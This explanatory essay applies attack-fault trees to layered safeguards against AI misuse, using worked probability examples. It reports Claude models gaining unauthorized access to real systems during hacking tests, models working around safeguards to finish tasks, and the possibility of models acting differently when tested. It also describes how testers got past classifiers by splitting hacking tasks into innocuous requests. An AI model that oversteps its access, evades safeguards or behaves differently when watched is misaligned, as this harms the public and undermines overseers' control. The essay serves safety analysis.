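Murray and colleagues tested whether their expert reviewers would notice bad numbers. They sent one reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the review process can catch errors that large, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

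A stronger test would compare the models' predictions with what actually happens. One model predicts that once AI solves all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to notice. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, they say, that would be strong evidence against the model.

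A rise in attacks would be harder to interpret, because attackers' habits, ransom payments and defenses change while AI models improve, making it difficult to attribute the rise to one level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues therefore look forward to controlled experiments in which some people attempt an attack step with AI and others without it, and want to publish their predictions before the results are known. Such experiments could test the probabilities for individual steps, but couldn't easily test the number of attackers or the loss per attack, the kinds of quantity the experts disagreed about most.

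## Do hybrid trees suit the layered safeguards around an AI system?

Murray and colleagues suggested adding to their models the chance that an attacker gets past an AI system's safeguards. A single number would have to cover very different events. An engineer may switch off a filter by mistake, an attacker may find a way around it, or one layer may fail by accident while an attacker defeats the other. An attack-fault tree, also called a hybrid tree, can represent each of these.

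### What is in a safeguard stack

In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how it tries to stop people from using its more capable models to build biological or chemical weapons. Its safeguard stack is fairly typical:

- Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI programs, check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones.
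- Access controls limit who can use a model without the classifiers. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions.
- Offline monitoring searches past conversations for attacks that the classifiers missed. Anthropic now relies on it less because it did not find the results actionable enough.
- A bounty program pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a dangerous field.
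- Outside firms search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys, and Anthropic then decides how to respond.

The last two items shorten the time that a weakness stays open. They don't block requests, so they would not be layers in a fault tree.

Refusal training is a weak layer against an attacker who searches online for a jailbreak. Anthropic says that many highly effective universal jailbreaks are public and get around the refusals of most current AI models unless classifiers also protect the model. In an attack tree, getting around the refusals this way would cost the attacker almost nothing.

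Two filters in a row are not always two layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the company blocks help with hacking. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes whatever looks related to hacking to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. A request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so an attacker has to fool only one of the two, which makes this an OR gate. If the probe missed 1% of harmful requests and the classifier missed 5% of the rest, about 6% would get through. Two independent layers with those miss rates would let through 0.05%.

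OpenAI uses similar layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking skills. It trains the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, limits access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and runs monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitoring covers both the model's reasoning and its actions, and OpenAI accepts that it may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

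### One flag for two layers

These layers can fail without an attacker. A classifier can go down in an outage, an engineer can misconfigure it, or flagged conversations can pile up faster than people can review them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a serious failure of this sort that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A single flag, intended only for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests.

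The flag belongs on both branches of a tree that has one for "nothing blocks the request" and another for "nobody notices it", so it is a minimal cut set by itself, like the household circuit that powers the smoke alarms. Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

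The flag was an accident, but an attacker could have used it. Anthropic says someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its contractors at the time. That path needs both a fault and an attack step. In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was available this way for about two weeks without its biology classifiers.

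Reviews can fall behind too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments for its models faster than it could vet them, and that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Reviews of flagged customer accounts could fail in the same ways.

Deliberate misuse also happens without any fault in the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. It includes only operations that Anthropic noticed, so it can't show how often attackers get past every safeguard.

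### A tree with two layers

Suppose a small stack consists of a classifier and account monitoring. An attacker needs weeks of dangerous help, so both layers have to fail. These figures are made up:

- Attacker gets weeks of dangerous help (AND)
  - Classifier does not block the requests (OR)
    - Outage or misconfiguration: fault, probability 0.02
    - Attacker finds a jailbreak: 100 hours
  - Monitoring does not stop the account (OR)
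    - Review backlog: fault, probability 0.1
    - Attacker disguises the pattern of requests: 40 hours

Both layers are down by accident with a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The Pareto method for attack-fault trees gives the attacker's other options:

| Hours the attacker can spend | Chance if they commit in advance | Chance if they see the faults first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
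| 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| 140 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker with 100 hours who sees the faults first succeeds unless both layers are working, so their chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.118. An attacker who commits in advance has a slightly lower chance, 0.1, and spends 100 hours every time, or 1,000 hours per success. The attacker who looks first doesn't attack when both layers are working, so they spend 0.018 × 40 + 0.098 × 100 = 10.5 hours on average, or about 89 hours per success.

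Patience helps even more. Suppose each fault lasts a month, every month is independent of the one before, and the attacker checks at the start of each month:

| Hours the attacker can spend | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The developer gains a lot by fixing faults quickly or hiding them from attackers. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need weeks or months of guidance to build a biological weapon. A fault that lasts an hour would be of little use to such a person, but one that lasts eleven months would give them enough time.

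Now suppose one flag can disable both layers, someone sets it wrongly with probability 0.01, and each layer's total fault probability stays the same. Anyone who tests the layers separately still measures fault probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1. But the chance that both are down rises from 0.002 to 0.011, and the chance that an attacker who does no work gets an opening within a year rises from 2.4% to 12%. The attacker with 100 hours has a slightly lower chance of success in any one month, 0.109, because the two faults now tend to coincide.

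### Where the hours would come from

To get a figure like 100 hours, a developer has to pay people to attack the real safeguards. Some tests instead measure the chance that an attack succeeds. Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. At 4.4% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 0.89.

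*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on a later version from the same company, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find, but it doesn't show that finding one takes 1,700 hours. If testers found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average of less than about 570 hours per jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5.1, one outside firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation, that rules out only an average of less than about 25 hours.

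The firm's testers did get around the safeguards by splitting hacking tasks into requests that looked harmless one at a time. In four sessions they produced a working attack, though a weaker AI model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without help from Fable 5.1. In the tree, this would be a separate branch that bypasses the classifier, so an estimate of how hard the classifier is to fool would not account for it.

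### From hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn such measurements into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

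Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after a given number of hours. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team measures. If a tester needs 50 hours, would have been banned three times, and each new account takes 8 hours, the total is 50 + 3 × 8 = 74 hours. The times for the layers are added together, as at the AND gate of an attack tree.

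The developer then calculates

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

A novice's chance of success depends on how long they are willing to keep trying, and safeguards lower it by using up that time. A novice who would have a 1% chance after 30 days with an assistant without safeguards needs those 30 days plus the time spent evading the safeguards to reach the same 1%.

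Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, a success causes $1 billion in damage, and the safeguards triple the time that everything takes:

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance without safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 3.1% | 0.6% |

The expected harm is $310 million a year without safeguards and $60 million with them. If novices would cause $20 million in harm without an assistant, the protected assistant adds $40 million. The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below a threshold set beforehand, say $50 million.

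Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They acknowledge that some assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative.

The same method can turn the two-layer tree's table into one number. Suppose 70% of attackers will spend less than 40 hours, 20% will spend at least 40 but less than 100, 8% at least 100 but less than 140, and 2% will spend 140 or more. If they commit in advance, their average chance of success is

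0.7 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.033.

The most persistent 2% account for about 60% of this. The tree keeps hours separate from chances, so the developer can change the guess about who attacks without remeasuring the safeguards.

The tree also includes the chance that the safeguards are off while the assistant is in use. The safety case mostly takes for granted that they will stay in place. Its evidence for this claim is the developer's own commitments and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither rules out an employee turning them off by setting a flag by mistake. If 2% of the novices used a channel with the safeguards off, the expected harm would rise from $60 million to $65 million, and the assistant would still be under the threshold. If word spread and 20% used it, the expected harm would be $110 million.

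### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Even accurate failure rates for each layer aren't enough to calculate how often all the layers fail together, because that also depends on how correlated the failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. With a beta factor of 0.1, the value used for the smoke alarms, all ten fail about one time in a hundred.

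Dung and Mai then compare seven ways of making an AI system safe with seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- The AI learns early in training to fake good behavior.
- Several AIs collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the AI misbehave in general.
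- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their seven techniques are ways of training or designing a model, so the comparison covers the model itself and leaves out outside layers such as monitoring. Three of them fit easily into current practice: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger AI. These three share five of the seven failure modes. Counting the overlaps in Dung and Mai's ratings gives similar figures for other combinations:

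| Techniques used together | Failure modes they share |
|---|---|
| People's ratings, AI ratings, weaker supervisor | 5 |
| People's ratings, representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate, representation engineering | 1 |
| Scientist AI, representation engineering | 0 |

Dung and Mai argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Littlewood and Strigini gave similar advice to buyers of intrusion detectors. Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai think it would be expensive, and that it would take a lot of research to find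 out whether it works alongside current methods.

The ratings are the judgment of two researchers, who describe the analysis as highly exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, the text says that iterated amplification, in which a person breaks tasks into pieces for AIs to solve, may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table rates it as prone to neither. The comparison is useful as a list of possible common causes, but it gives no probabilities from which to estimate a common-cause fraction.

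### If the model works against its safeguards

In some of these failure modes, the model acts against the people who are supposed to control it. It is unclear whether a tree should represent it as an attacker or as a part that sometimes fails.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside firm had left access open. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the test could measure their abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

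The incidents required both a fault (an open connection) and a model that attacked a real system. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models were reckless in pursuing a narrow goal and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. Its system card also reports rare cases of a model working around safeguards to finish a user's task, rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

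Whether the analyst treats the model as a source of random faults or as an attacker can change the result a thousandfold. Suppose a test environment is left open by mistake in 2% of runs, and a model steps outside its task in 1 run in 1,000. If the two events are independent, they coincide in 1 run in 50,000. But a model that steps outside its task whenever it notices an opening would do so in 2% of runs, and tests in properly sealed environments would never reveal this behavior. Such a model resembles the attacker who sees which faults have occurred before acting, except that nobody knows what cost to assign to the leaves that represent its actions.

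Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 estimates the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It multiplies the probability of such behavior, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that the safeguards would fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this an accounting identity, which is true but helps only if somebody can measure the factors. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's view that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from a pervasive problem that nobody has detected, arguing that a company whose testing missed the problem is unlikely to have protected itself against it. In an AND gate that combines the two failures, the safeguards are therefore probably much more likely to fail given that testing has failed.

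Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low in August, citing uncertainty after the incidents. Unlike a machine part, a model might recognize when it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere, which would make any such rating harder to trust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

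### Leaves that go out of date

A jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find may take minutes to copy. If somebody publishes one that defeats the classifier in the two-layer tree, the probability of success rises from 0.002 to 0.1 for an attacker who does no work, and to 1 for an attacker with 40 hours. By contrast, a machine part's failure rate doesn't jump because another part of the same type failed somewhere else.

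Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking includes a score for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The other three scores cover how much it adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how much effort it takes to use. A score can also fall even if the jailbreak doesn't change. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner now detects that flaw.

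Clymer and colleagues deal with leaks by simulating one. In their example, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices need time to make progress. A developer who fixes the problem or restricts access within one month therefore keeps the risk below the threshold. This doesn't work if an attacker can do great harm with a few requests, a case they leave to future work.

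Developers also keep changing the defenses. Anthropic has altered its classifiers repeatedly since May 2025, and generally runs a new bounty program before a significant change. The time testers needed to get past one version may not apply to the next. In a tree, the developer has to replace only the classifier's leaf, but someone still has to test each new version.

An analyst also cannot list every way into a system that accepts any text. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The only practical choice is probably to put all such tricks on a single leaf, "attacker finds a jailbreak", and rely on testers to estimate its cost.

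A tree can help an analyst find faults that affect several layers, but only if it includes the right parts of the system. Anthropic's February 2026 report described its safeguards at length but, as the company later acknowledged, did not consider the contractor platforms. A tree based on that report would have had no leaf for the flag. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar unknown problems exist. An engineer drawing a tree for the contractor platforms would have had to ask which settings could turn off the blocking and which could turn off the logging. The flag would have answered both questions, and the engineer could have found it without using any probabilities.
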